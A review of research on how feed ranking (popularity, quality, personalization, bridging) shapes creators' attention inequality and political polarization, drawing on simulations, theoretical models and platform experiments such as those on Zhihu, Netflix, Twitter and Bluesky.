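### French news channels on YouTube

Ravazzi and colleagues compared their model with data from YouTube. They began with all 316,908 videos that 47 prominent French news channels published from 2006 to 2023. They then kept only the 21 channels that published most regularly and the period from June 2020 to July 2023. They measured each channel's popularity as its share of the group's views in a given week.

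These shares moved irregularly from week to week, but for most channels, including France Inter, Brut and BFMTV, the average since the start of the period levelled off. Two channels, Le Parisien and Le HuffPost, showed lasting trends, which Ravazzi and colleagues think may reflect outside events or changes in quality. They conclude that the data are consistent with a random process whose long-run averages settle.

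The data fit the model, but they would also fit many other models. An average over a growing period levels off almost automatically. After 150 weeks, one more week can move it by less than 0.7 percentage points, even if a channel goes from no views to all of them. Choosing the channels with the most regular output also favours stability. The averages would settle even if popularity had no feedback effect and each channel's audience varied randomly from week to week around a fixed level.

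*Dominance or Fair Play in Social Networks* (Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a rival model, which shares an author with this one. It explains influencers' success by how actively they post, their skill at making viral content, outside events and the platform's amplification. It also gives conditions under which popularity has a stable long-run distribution, so settled averages can't distinguish the two models.

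Ravazzi and colleagues did not estimate the three weights from the data, and they say their model is meant to explain mechanisms, not to predict the path of any particular channel. The most important unknown is how much weight quality has compared with popularity. To measure it, researchers would have to find out whether a channel that gains views by chance one week gets more views the next, even though its videos are no better.

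## Attention inequality between creators in simulated feeds and on real platforms

On a real platform, it is hard to tell how much of a channel's lead comes from quality rather than luck. Morini and colleagues removed quality from their simulation, so any inequality must come from the ranking, the social network or chance. They compared six kinds of feed.

### Six feeds with equally good posts

The simulation has 1,000 users, who are also the creators, and runs for 30 days in hourly rounds. An active user publishes a post 30% of the time, comments 50% of the time and reacts, for example with a like, 20% of the time. To comment or react, the user opens a feed of 12 posts from the last 36 hours and picks one at random. Comments can appear in feeds too, so they count as posts.

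The users form a fixed network with about 20 connections each on average. The least connected have 10 and the best connected has 182. Three of the feeds ignore these connections:

- Newest first.
- Popularity, a weighted count of reactions and comments so far.
- Collaborative filtering, which finds the 50 users whose likes overlap most with the viewer's and ranks posts by how many of those users liked them.

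The other three favour accounts the viewer follows:

- Followed accounts, newest first. These accounts get up to 60% of the feed, and posts from the whole site fill the rest.
- Followed accounts by popularity, with the same division of the feed.
- Several signals, a weighted score that includes a post's age, whether the viewer follows its author and how often the viewer liked that author before.

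| Feed | Creators who appeared in any feed | Gini coefficient, creators | Posts that appeared in any feed | Gini coefficient, posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 99.6% | 0.32 | 38% | 0.68 |
| Popularity | 29% | 0.85 | 1.8% | 0.99 |
| Collaborative filtering | 100% | 0.26 | 99% | 0.20 |
| Followed accounts, newest first | 100% | 0.37 | 93% | 0.57 |
| Followed accounts, popularity | 100% | 0.73 | 74% | 0.84 |
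| Several signals | 100% | 0.43 | 98% | 0.46 |

Under popularity ranking, 71% of creators never appeared in anyone's feed. That would produce a Gini coefficient of 0.71 even if the remaining creators had shared attention equally. Among those who appeared, the coefficient was about 0.49.

Under popularity ranking, a post's early popularity closely predicted its later exposure. The correlation between the two was already 0.98 two hours after publication. It peaked at about 0.77 when the feed ranked posts from followed accounts by popularity, and stayed below 0.03 under collaborative filtering.

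Collaborative filtering would probably spread attention less equally on a real site than in the simulation. The simulated likes are random, so no items stay popular for the method to favour. Morini and colleagues point out that earlier studies found it amplified popularity when real users' likes were already concentrated on a few items.

Under popularity ranking, each post starts with no popularity and drops out after 36 hours, so a creator with one successful post has no advantage with the next. If each month's outcome were independent, a creator with a 71% chance of going unseen in one month would have a 35% chance of going unseen for three. When Morini and colleagues extended the simulation to 90 days, a similar share of creators, 33%, went unseen, and the Gini coefficient fell to 0.64. In the two-sided model of Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, a new item inherits the visibility of its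 predecessor, so a lucky creator can stay ahead.

Feed length and how long posts stay available also affect the share of creators who appear under popularity ranking. Doubling the feed to 24 posts raised this share from 29% to 56%. Removing posts after 24 hours instead of 36 raised it from 29% to 39%.

### Why followers matter

When feeds ranked posts from followed accounts by popularity, nearly every creator appeared in somebody's feed, but the remaining inequality lasted longer. The Gini coefficient was still about 0.71 after 90 days, higher than under site-wide popularity ranking.

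When feeds reserve places for followed accounts, a creator's connections determine how many feeds a post can easily enter. Suppose one creator has 182 connections and another has 10. If the whole site shares one popularity list, their posts compete on the same terms, and Morini and colleagues found no clear relationship between connections and exposure in that case. But if each feed reserves about seven of its 12 places for followed accounts, the first creator's post can compete for those places in 182 feeds and the second creator's in only 10. More appearances bring more reactions, which move the post up in all of those feeds and on the list that fills the remaining places, and the creator's next post starts with the same advantage.

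Ranking posts from followed accounts by popularity, instead of showing the newest ones, let the best-connected 5% of creators reach up to 40 percentage points more of the site's users. Most creators with few or moderately many connections reached fewer users. In a network where everyone had between 7 and 37 connections, the Gini coefficient under popularity ranking was only 0.51.

Following offers less protection against concentration in a larger system:

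| Feed | Gini coefficient, creators (1,000 users) | Gini coefficient, creators (10,000 users) | Creators who appeared (10,000 users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 0.32 | 0.71 | 45% |
| Popularity | 0.85 | 0.99 | 2.8% |
| Collaborative filtering | 0.26 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Followed accounts, newest first | 0.37 | 0.58 | 100% |
| Followed accounts, popularity | 0.73 | 0.93 | 88% |
| Several signals | 0.43 | 0.41 | 100% |

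Ten times as many users publish about ten times as many posts, but a feed still holds only 12. The average number of connections also rises from 20 to 198, because the researchers kept the network's density constant. Followed accounts publish far more posts than their seven places in the feed can hold, and the most popular posts in one large circle of accounts are often the most popular in others too. Real users don't gain connections in proportion to the size of the site, so a large platform may not behave like the larger simulation.

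Morini and colleagues did not test quality ranking, which could not have distinguished between posts because every post was equally good. Their results therefore don't show whether quality ranking would divide attention more evenly than popularity ranking. The simulated creators also didn't change what they made in response to the attention they got.

### Fairness to individual creators

If some creators are better than others, users may benefit from a degree of inequality. Another test of a ranking is whether the better creators end up with more followers. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025) study this in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, using a model where all users agree on who is better. In each round, the platform recommends one creator to each user. The user follows that creator only if the creator is better than everyone the user already follows. Under popularity ranking, a creator's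 chance of being recommended is proportional to their number of followers plus one.

An outcome is fair to the i-th best creator if that creator ranks i-th or higher by number of followers. Fairness in this sense doesn't require equal follower counts. Suppose every user eventually sees all the creators, in random order. The i-th best gains a follower whenever a user sees that creator before any of the better ones, which has probability 1/i. All users then follow the best creator, and on average half follow the second-best and 2% follow the 50th-best. With 100 creators, these expected follower counts are perfectly fair by this definition, but their Gini coefficient is 0.62.

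A platform could guarantee this result by showing every possible order of creators to the same number of users. But ten creators can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so Jaoua and colleagues propose showing each user only two creators at first, with every ordered pair shown to the same number of users.

Suppose there are three creators, A, B and C, from best to worst, and six users, one for each order in which a user can see two of them. In the first round, all six users follow the creator they see, so each creator gains two followers. In the second round, A gains the two users who saw B or C first, B gains the one who saw C first, and C gains nobody. The totals are 4, 3 and 2, in order of quality. After these two rounds, the platform can use any ranking.

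The simulation had 100 creators and 49,500 users, or five users per pair. Without the paired comparisons, the worst-treated creator got a fair outcome in 57% of runs under popularity ranking and 58% under random recommendations. With them, each creator got a fair outcome in at least 80% of runs, and users found good creators about as quickly.

Random recommendations were hardly fairer than popularity ranking, so popularity feedback can't be the only problem. Creators of similar quality also have similar expected follower counts. If all users see everyone in random order, the 50th-best creator averages 990 followers and the 51st-best averages 971. Each count typically varies by about 31, so the 51st-best often ends up with more followers. This counts as unfair to the 50th-best, even though that creator may lose very few followers.

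The comparisons need more users if people sometimes misjudge creators. By Jaoua and colleagues' formula, a platform whose users act on their true preference 90% of the time needs 22 users per pair for a 95% chance of ranking the better creator ahead. At 70%, it needs 266 users per pair, or 2.6 million users for 100 creators.

Paired comparisons work best on a new platform. Jaoua and colleagues tested this with 100 film-noir titles from MovieLens, using past ratings to set the starting popularity and IMDb scores to measure quality. Users' later choices were simulated. When the platform started with less than 5% of the past ratings, paired comparisons gave more fair outcomes than popularity ranking or random recommendations. With more history, the advantage disappeared, and popularity ranking eventually did better. One reason is that users in the model never unfollow anyone. If everyone already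 follows the best and third-best creators but not the second-best, no ranking can give the second-best more followers than the third-best.

### A ranking change on Zhihu

Experiments on live platforms usually change the ranking for a random group of viewers. Creators still get most of their attention from other viewers, so these experiments can't measure how a platform-wide change would affect creators. Music Lab avoided this problem by running several separate markets, whereas a live platform has only one market.

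The platform studies below describe existing feeds or test changes smaller than a switch between popularity ranking and quality ranking. None compares the two rankings or measures how a switch would affect attention concentration. Zhihu, China's largest social question-and-answer site, came closest to a full change of policy on 5 December 2014, when it replaced a popularity-based order of answers with an algorithm designed to depend less on accumulated popularity.

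*When Rankings Get Fair* (Zou, 2026) uses a regression discontinuity in time, which looks for a sudden jump in the outcomes at the date of the change. After the change, questions received more answers and creators posted more answers per week. Creators also gained upvotes and followers faster, with larger effects for those who had joined more recently. Because the change affected everyone at once, there was no untreated group, so the design assumes that nothing else shifted these outcomes at the same time.

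This is encouraging for newcomers, but faster growth may not mean a much larger share of attention, since upvotes rose more generally. It also doesn't contradict the simulations of Zhu and colleagues, in which popularity ranking led to more spending on production than constant ranking. Creators in those simulations choose only the quality of one item, whereas Zou counts how many answers people write.

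Upvotes also rose faster than bookmarks. Zou treats bookmarks as the more stable signal of quality and concludes that upvotes had become less informative. The mix of answers may also have changed, for example towards answers that people enjoy once but don't need to save. Either way, a ranking that relies on upvotes would need to account for the change in what an upvote means.

### Removing popular creators from recommendations

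In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues describe an eight-day experiment they ran in January 2021 on a video platform they call Platform V. They took the most-followed 0.3% of creators and blocked a random 15% of them from the recommendations of one group of users. This reduced the typical popularity of recommended creators by about 26%. The recommendations, including their personalization, otherwise stayed the same.

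The analysis covered 100,000 users who had both watched and uploaded videos in the previous month. Users who no longer saw the blocked creators watched 1.34% less than the control group but uploaded 2.71% more videos.

Greater rewards from attention can't easily explain the extra uploads. The users' likes, comments and shares per video did not change significantly, and they did not gain more followers. Zeng and colleagues suggest instead that people who watch less have more time to make videos, or that people who see creators with less popularity may feel they have a better chance themselves. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

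Models in which creators respond only to their own attention and costs leave out this effect. It also makes it harder for a platform to choose a policy. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Zeng and colleagues find that it is often best to recommend somewhat less popular creators to certain groups of users, but this depends on how much the platform values an upload compared with viewing time.

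### Giving small creators more or less exposure

In *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, Hu, Huang and Zhang analysed two 2022 experiments on a short-video platform in Asia. They define small creators as those with fewer than 1,000 followers, about 99% of creators on the platform.

In the first experiment, the platform removed a random half of small creators' videos from the pool of possible recommendations for 4.5 million viewers, with another 9.1 million viewers as the control group. The removal increased average viewing time by 0.33%. This is consistent with the fall in viewing when Zeng and colleagues blocked popular creators. In both cases, viewers watched more on average when more of the recommendations came from established creators.

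The most active viewers, who make up about 2% of viewers but account for 42% of viewing time, reacted differently. The estimates imply that their viewing fell by about 0.1%. That drop could be due to chance, but the difference between their reaction and other viewers' was statistically significant. Hu, Huang and Zhang think active viewers value the wider range of topics that small creators cover. Small creators' videos may also be worse on average, since viewers finish only 16% of them, compared with 36% for other creators.

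The second experiment lasted two weeks and gave some small creators more weight in the ranking. Their exposure rose to 3.7 times that of the control group, and they gained 3.9 times as many new followers. These gains were roughly proportional, so viewers were about as ready to follow these creators as before. The creators also made 5.9% more videos, with no loss of quality.

At this rate, doubling a creator's exposure would increase output by only about 3%, whereas in the two-sided model with quadratic costs, doubling attention doubles quality. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the experiment counted videos and the model's figure is for their quality. But if creators respond this weakly, attention affects what they make much less than the model assumes, and a platform could rank more strongly before early leads become permanent.

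Two weeks may be too short to show a change in creators' activity. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025), which describes a system on the video platform Kwai, notes that this activity usually takes a long time to rise. Kwai's individual tests therefore count how many new items reach 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 exposures, and a longer test measures activity.

Among small creators, those who were already more popular benefited more from extra exposure. A boost intended to help small creators as a group could therefore increase inequality among them.

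### Better recommendations on Netflix

Showing fewer popular items doesn't always reduce viewing. For *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Aridor, Chou and colleagues studied 8.6 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the old recommendation algorithm, while the other received every improvement Netflix introduced during that time.

The improvements increased total viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones, but had little effect on the least popular titles. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the system recommends a hit when it can't predict what else a viewer would like. Better algorithms need less data to find a good match, so they recommend hits less often. Moderately popular titles gain the most because they have enough data and a large enough potential audience,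 while niche titles often lack both.

An earlier model of Netflix viewing, in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), supports this explanation. The paper estimates that most of the extra viewing from recommendations comes from matching people with suitable titles, not from exposure alone, and that the gains are largest for moderately popular titles.

The video platforms removed some videos without otherwise changing the recommendation system, whereas Netflix improved the match between viewers and titles. A platform may therefore be able to reduce concentration without losing viewers if it knows their individual tastes well enough. Netflix's result concerns films and series already in its catalogue, and it doesn't show whether the shift changes what creators produce.

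### Earnings on Patreon

Data on creators' incomes are scarce. In *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025) used earnings from Patreon, where fans pay creators for extra content. Patreon does little to help users discover creators, so creators mostly bring their audiences from other platforms. They compared creators who used only one other platform, using data from March 2018, 2021 and 2024.

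Among high earners, the number of creators at each level of earnings x is roughly proportional to $x^{-a}$. A lower exponent a means more inequality. At a = 2, half as many creators earn more than $2,000 a month as earn more than $1,000. The exponent was 1.80 for creators on YouTube. On Instagram, it fell from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84, so the share of creators above a given level who also earn more than twice that amount rose from about 47% to 56%.

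Exponents also fell for YouTube, Twitch and Facebook over the period, which would fit with recommendation algorithms becoming more important. But earnings depend on how many viewers become paying fans and how much each fan pays, as well as on attention. Strauss and colleagues can't separate these factors, and they had to estimate many missing earnings, especially for larger creators. The mix of creators on Patreon may also have changed.

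### Exposure on Twitter and Bluesky

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, compared the algorithmic and chronological Twitter feeds of the same people at the same time in February 2023. The average participant in their main sample of 376 saw posts from about 85 accounts in the chronological feed but only 47 in the algorithmic feed.

Centralization, which is roughly the gap between the reach of the most widely seen account and that of the average account, as a share of participants, was 0.24 in the chronological feeds and 0.46 in the algorithmic ones. Without the account of Elon Musk, who owned the platform, it would have been slightly lower in the algorithmic feeds than in the chronological ones. Musk reached 94 participants in the chronological feeds and 179 in the algorithmic ones, while the next most widely seen account reached 74 and 68.

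Prominent accounts didn't always gain exposure from the algorithm. Efstratiou and colleagues found that accounts with the old verification badge, such as those of businesses and government officials, lost exposure compared with unverified ones, while accounts that Musk replied to or retweeted gained exposure. The comparison describes one platform at an unusual time, and the platform's algorithm used many signals besides popularity.

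Accounts in both Twitter feeds posted different content, so some may have gained exposure because people preferred their posts. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, avoided this problem by looking for identical posts on Bluesky, where anyone can create a feed with its own ranking. From February to April 2026, they recorded the top 50 posts in 1,366 feeds about every ten minutes. They found 64,853 sets of posts with exactly the same text, published by different authors within two hours of each other.

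In a third of the sets, one copy reached the top 50 while another did not. The result was closely related to the author's history on the feed. When a newcomer, whose posts had never appeared in that feed, competed with an author whose posts had, the newcomer's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. Even when the newcomer had more followers, their copy ranked lower 74% of the time.

This pattern resembles popularity feedback within each feed, but Wang and Singhal couldn't see how most of the feeds worked. A feed that accepts posts only from a fixed list of authors would produce the same pattern without using popularity. The posts were mostly headlines, fan hashtags and greetings, so people who post more original work may have different chances of getting attention.

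## How ranking can split content and tastes into opposed groups

So far, this report has described an item's quality with a single number. Suppose 90% of left-leaning users and 10% of right-leaning users accept one video, while half of each group accept another. If the groups are equally large, both videos have a quality of 0.5, although only the first divides the audience along political lines. A model of polarization therefore has to include the direction of people's tastes as well as how much they like an item.

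### Tastes as directions

*User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) represents each user and each creator by an arrow of length 1. The arrows can have many dimensions, such as politics, humour and pace. The match between a user u and a creator v is the inner product ⟨u, v⟩, which equals the cosine of the angle between them since both have length 1. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. Users like creators within 90° of their taste and dislike those further away.

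Each round has three steps:

1. The platform shows each user one creator. In the main example, creator i's chance is proportional to $e^{\lambda\langle u,\,v_i\rangle}$, where λ is the strength of personalization. (Lin and colleagues call it β.) At λ = 0, all creators are equally likely. At λ = 1, a perfect match is 7.4 times as likely as a creator with the opposite taste, and at λ = 3 it is about 400 times as likely.
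2. Each user's taste moves towards a creator the user likes and away from one the user dislikes. The new arrow is $u + \eta_u f v$, rescaled to length 1. The factor f is positive for a liked creator and negative for a disliked one, and $\eta_u$ sets the speed.
3. Each creator moves towards the viewers who liked the item and away from those who disliked it. The new arrow is v plus $\eta_c$ times the average of $\text{sign}(\langle u, v\rangle)\,u$ over everyone who saw the item, again rescaled.

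For example, if $\eta_u = 0.2$, $\eta_c = 0.1$ and f = ±1, a user and a creator who are 60° apart turn towards each other, the user by about 9° and the creator by about 5°. If they are 120° apart, they turn away from each other by the same amounts.

### The polarization theorem

Lin and colleagues prove that this process ends with all arrows along a single line, under three conditions:

- Every creator always has at least some fixed chance $p_0 > 0$ of reaching every user.
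- Whenever a user likes or dislikes a creator, the size of f is at least $L_f > 0$ and at most 1.
- Tastes change slowly enough, with $\eta_u < 1/2$ and $\eta_c \le \eta_u L_f/2$.

From almost any starting point, all users and creators then get arbitrarily close to one direction or its exact opposite. They may all end up on the same side, which Lin and colleagues call consensus, or split into two camps, which is polarization in the usual sense. The theorem doesn't determine which will occur.

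The proof first shows that such a state is permanent: once all arrows are close to one line, each update only combines arrows that are already close to it. It then shows that some sequence of recommendations always leads there. With two creators, A and B, the sequence is roughly this:

1. Show everyone A. Users who like A gather around it, and users who dislike A gather at the opposite pole. B has no audience and stays where it is.
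2. Replace the arrows at the opposite pole with their mirror images. This doesn't change how the market develops, because likes become dislikes and the direction of each movement reverses too. All users now form one cluster with A. If B is more than 90° away, replace it with its mirror image as well. (A creator almost exactly at a right angle needs an extra step.)
3. Show B to one user and A to everyone else. B and that user move towards each other and meet partway.
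4. Show everyone A again. The user returns to the cluster, but B keeps the ground it has gained. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until B joins the cluster.

At the speeds in the example, each repetition shrinks the remaining gap (1 minus the cosine of the angle) by at least about a third. For larger markets, Lin and colleagues add one creator at a time.

Each step in this sequence has some chance of happening, so given unlimited time the market will eventually reach the line, even though no platform would follow the sequence on purpose. The proof doesn't usefully estimate how long this takes. With 100 users and 50 equally likely creators, the chance of any particular set of recommendations in one round is about $10^{-170}$. But in simulations the market polarized within 1,000 rounds, because many other sequences lead to the same result.

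### Why adding variety can backfire

Platforms often try to broaden what people see by sending a little traffic to random creators, or by giving a bonus to items unlike those a user saw recently. Both methods leave every creator with some chance of reaching every user, so the theorem still applies.

Creators with the same audience move in the same direction. Suppose two creators are 80° apart, and each has a group of fans who share its taste exactly. If the platform shows each creator only to its own fans, nobody moves. If it shows both creators equally to everyone, both groups converge on the direction halfway between them. If the creators start 100° apart instead, each group dislikes the other, and showing both creators to everyone drives the groups apart until they are exact opposites.

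Top-k truncation, which shows each user only the k creators who match best, can prevent this. With n creators, the market can then remain divided into ⌊n/k⌋ clusters (n/k rounded down). With 50 creators and k = 10, for example, there can be five clusters of ten creators, and each user sees creators from only one cluster. Lin and colleagues prove that such states are stable, but they don't prove that the market always reaches them.

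They tested the idea with 50 creators and 100 users in ten dimensions, running 1,000 rounds from 100 random starts. The tendency to polarization is the average size of the match between creators, ignoring its sign, so it is 1 when all creators lie along one line. Variety is the variance of the creators that a user is likely to see. At λ = 1, the results were:

| Creators available to each user (k) | Tendency to polarization | Average match with users | Variety for each user |
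|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (no limit) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Randomly chosen directions would give a tendency of about 0.27, so at k = 1 creators stay about as varied as they were at the start. Truncation produces many separate niches instead of two opposed groups, but each user sees only one kind of content.

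The variety of 0.42 without a limit is misleading. At λ = 1, a user in a polarized market with two equal camps sees the opposite camp about 12% of the time, which counts as variety even though only two kinds of content exist. The average distance between creators can also mislead. It is about 1.0 for two equal camps but only about 0.4 when 90% of creators are in one camp, though both markets are fully polarized.

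Lin and colleagues repeated the test with 2,000 users and 2,000 creators, whose starting positions came from MovieLens film ratings. At λ = 1, the tendency to polarization fell from 1.00 with no limit on k to 0.41 at k = 500 and 0.20 at k = 10. Only the starting positions came from real data, so the test doesn't show that film viewers' tastes change as the model assumes.

In the ten-dimensional simulation at λ = 1, hiding only the creators that a user dislikes made nearly everyone converge on the same taste, with an average distance between creators of 0.13. Nobody saw anything that would push them away, so the remaining influences pulled people together. Allowing only creators within 45° of the user's taste worked much better, with an average distance of 1.38 and a tendency to polarization of 0.30.

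The simulations broke some of the theorem's conditions, but the market still polarized in nearly all runs without truncation. Polarization was weaker when some parts of users' tastes could not change. Lin and colleagues suggest that such fixed tastes may be one reason real platforms are less polarized than the theorem implies. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) also limits how far creators can drift by giving their original opinions a lasting influence.

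### Which kind of quality the platform measures

The model of Lin and colleagues ranks content by personal relevance and includes neither popularity nor quality, so it can't show which of the two is the better ranking signal. Its implications for quality ranking depend on how the platform measures quality.

If quality means the average acceptance rate among all users, quality ranking, like popularity ranking, shows everyone the same mix of creators. Audiences then overlap as they do at λ = 0, the setting that led to the fastest polarization. If quality means the probability that a particular user accepts an item, strong quality ranking works more like a high λ or a small k. It can preserve many kinds of content while showing each user only a few of them.

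Popularity ranking can also lead to a monopoly. In the model with one creator, users who like the creator gather around it, while the rest gather at the opposite pole. Attention is then fully concentrated and tastes are fully polarized. This outcome requires people to keep watching a creator they dislike, but on a real platform many would leave.

Lin and colleagues note that good work can appeal to people with different tastes. For example, a well-made cooking video may also entertain gamers and pet lovers. Lin and colleagues suggest rewarding creators for improving quality instead of changing their style, but they leave this out of the model.

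### Popularity ranking with political news

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2025) tested two forms of popularity ranking on people. Participants saw ten articles about the same event, two for each of five political positions from extreme left to extreme right. They clicked on one and then said whether they would like or share it.

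In a first experiment, 432 people saw the articles in random order. They favoured articles that matched their own position. Almost half of the participants with extreme views liked or shared what they read, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists. A ranking that rewards likes and shares therefore gives people with extreme views more influence.

The second experiment had 1,534 participants and compared two rankings:

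- a single list for everyone, sorted by clicks
- separate lists for left, centre and right, on which a like or share counted as much as 100 extra clicks

The researchers ran each ranking three times on each of four topics, with about 250 participants per run. The average positions of the articles were as follows, with 1 at the top:

| Articles | Single list, clicks only | List for the left, likes and shares rewarded | List for the right, likes and shares rewarded |
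|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Moderate left | 4.7 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Centre | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Moderate right | 6.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Extreme right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 3.2 |

On the separate lists, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less on centrist ones. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly. Clicked articles were further from the centre on average for every topic, though the increase was not significant for climate change. The gap between what the left and the right clicked on widened for every topic except gender policies.

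Participants in the same run influenced one another through the ranking, so their clicks are not independent. The pattern of significant results held when D'Ignazi and colleagues grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, but three runs per topic are too few for a test that compares whole runs. The experiment also changed two features at once. In simulations, each feature widened the gap between left and right, and personalization widened it more.

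Personalization increases division in this experiment but reduces it in the model of Lin and colleagues. The number of dimensions may partly explain the difference. The model has ten, so personalized recommendations can support many unrelated niches, but on the experiment's left–right scale, separate lists mostly separate the two sides. The articles and people's political views also stayed fixed in the experiment, so it measured what people clicked on, not whether tastes or content changed.

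### Ranking by what users say they want

A platform could instead ask people what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Each user rated about 20 tweets, half from Twitter's engagement-ranked feed and half from a chronological feed. The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see.

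Tweets in the engagement feed were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents than those in the chronological feed, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They also made users feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. Tweets in the feed built from users' stated preferences were less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement feed, but almost entirely because that feed left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed, and users' feelings towards either side did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

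These 20 tweets may have included few civil posts from political opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more content from their own side. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gives more reason for optimism. It found that the news young adults chose for themselves differed even more from an engagement-maximizing feed than a random order did, and suggests that ranking by these choices could expose people to a wider range of views. However, 30% of its interviewees were political independents, who may be more open to both sides.

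### Ranking by approval across groups

Bridging-based ranking promotes items that opposing groups both value. In the example at the start of this section, it would favour the video that half of each group accept, even though the two videos have the same average quality.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this idea and several others in a randomized experiment with 9,386 people in the United States. From September 2024 to February 2025, participants either kept their usual feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or saw one of five alternatives through a browser extension. The main measure was affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

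| Feed | Change in affective polarization, standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All five alternatives together | −0.027 |
| Constructive posts promoted, toxic posts demoted | −0.042 |
| News from credible, politically varied sources added | −0.044 |
| Constructive posts promoted | Not significant |
| Political posts replaced with ones that challenge party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Political posts replaced with ones that both parties would value | Not significant |

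The last of these is the closest to ranking by approval across groups, but it used approval predicted by a language model rather than people's actual votes. The estimate for every alternative pointed towards less polarization, though some of the differences between the alternatives may be due to chance.

The combined effect was statistically significant (p < 0.05) but small. The gap in warmth toward the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, equal to about two and a half years of its long-term growth in the United States. Stray and colleagues note that an earlier ten-day experiment on X narrowed the gap by a similar amount, 2.1 points. In their own study, they found no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news. Participants also rated their experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard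 deviations.

Across all five alternatives, daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. But the feed of posts that both parties would value reduced time on X.

A feed can also change political views without dividing people further. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of switching X users between chronological and algorithmic feeds. The algorithm promoted conservative content and led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. The algorithm had no detectable effect on partisanship. According to Nature Asia, users who received the algorithmic feed also adopted more conservative policy priorities, while switching it off had little effect on users' views.

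The experiment by Stray and colleagues, like others on a small share of viewers, couldn't show how creators would adapt. The researchers expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more, partly because creators would gain from making constructive posts. That is plausible, but creators could also learn to imitate whatever scores as constructive, much as they use clickbait to attract engagement.
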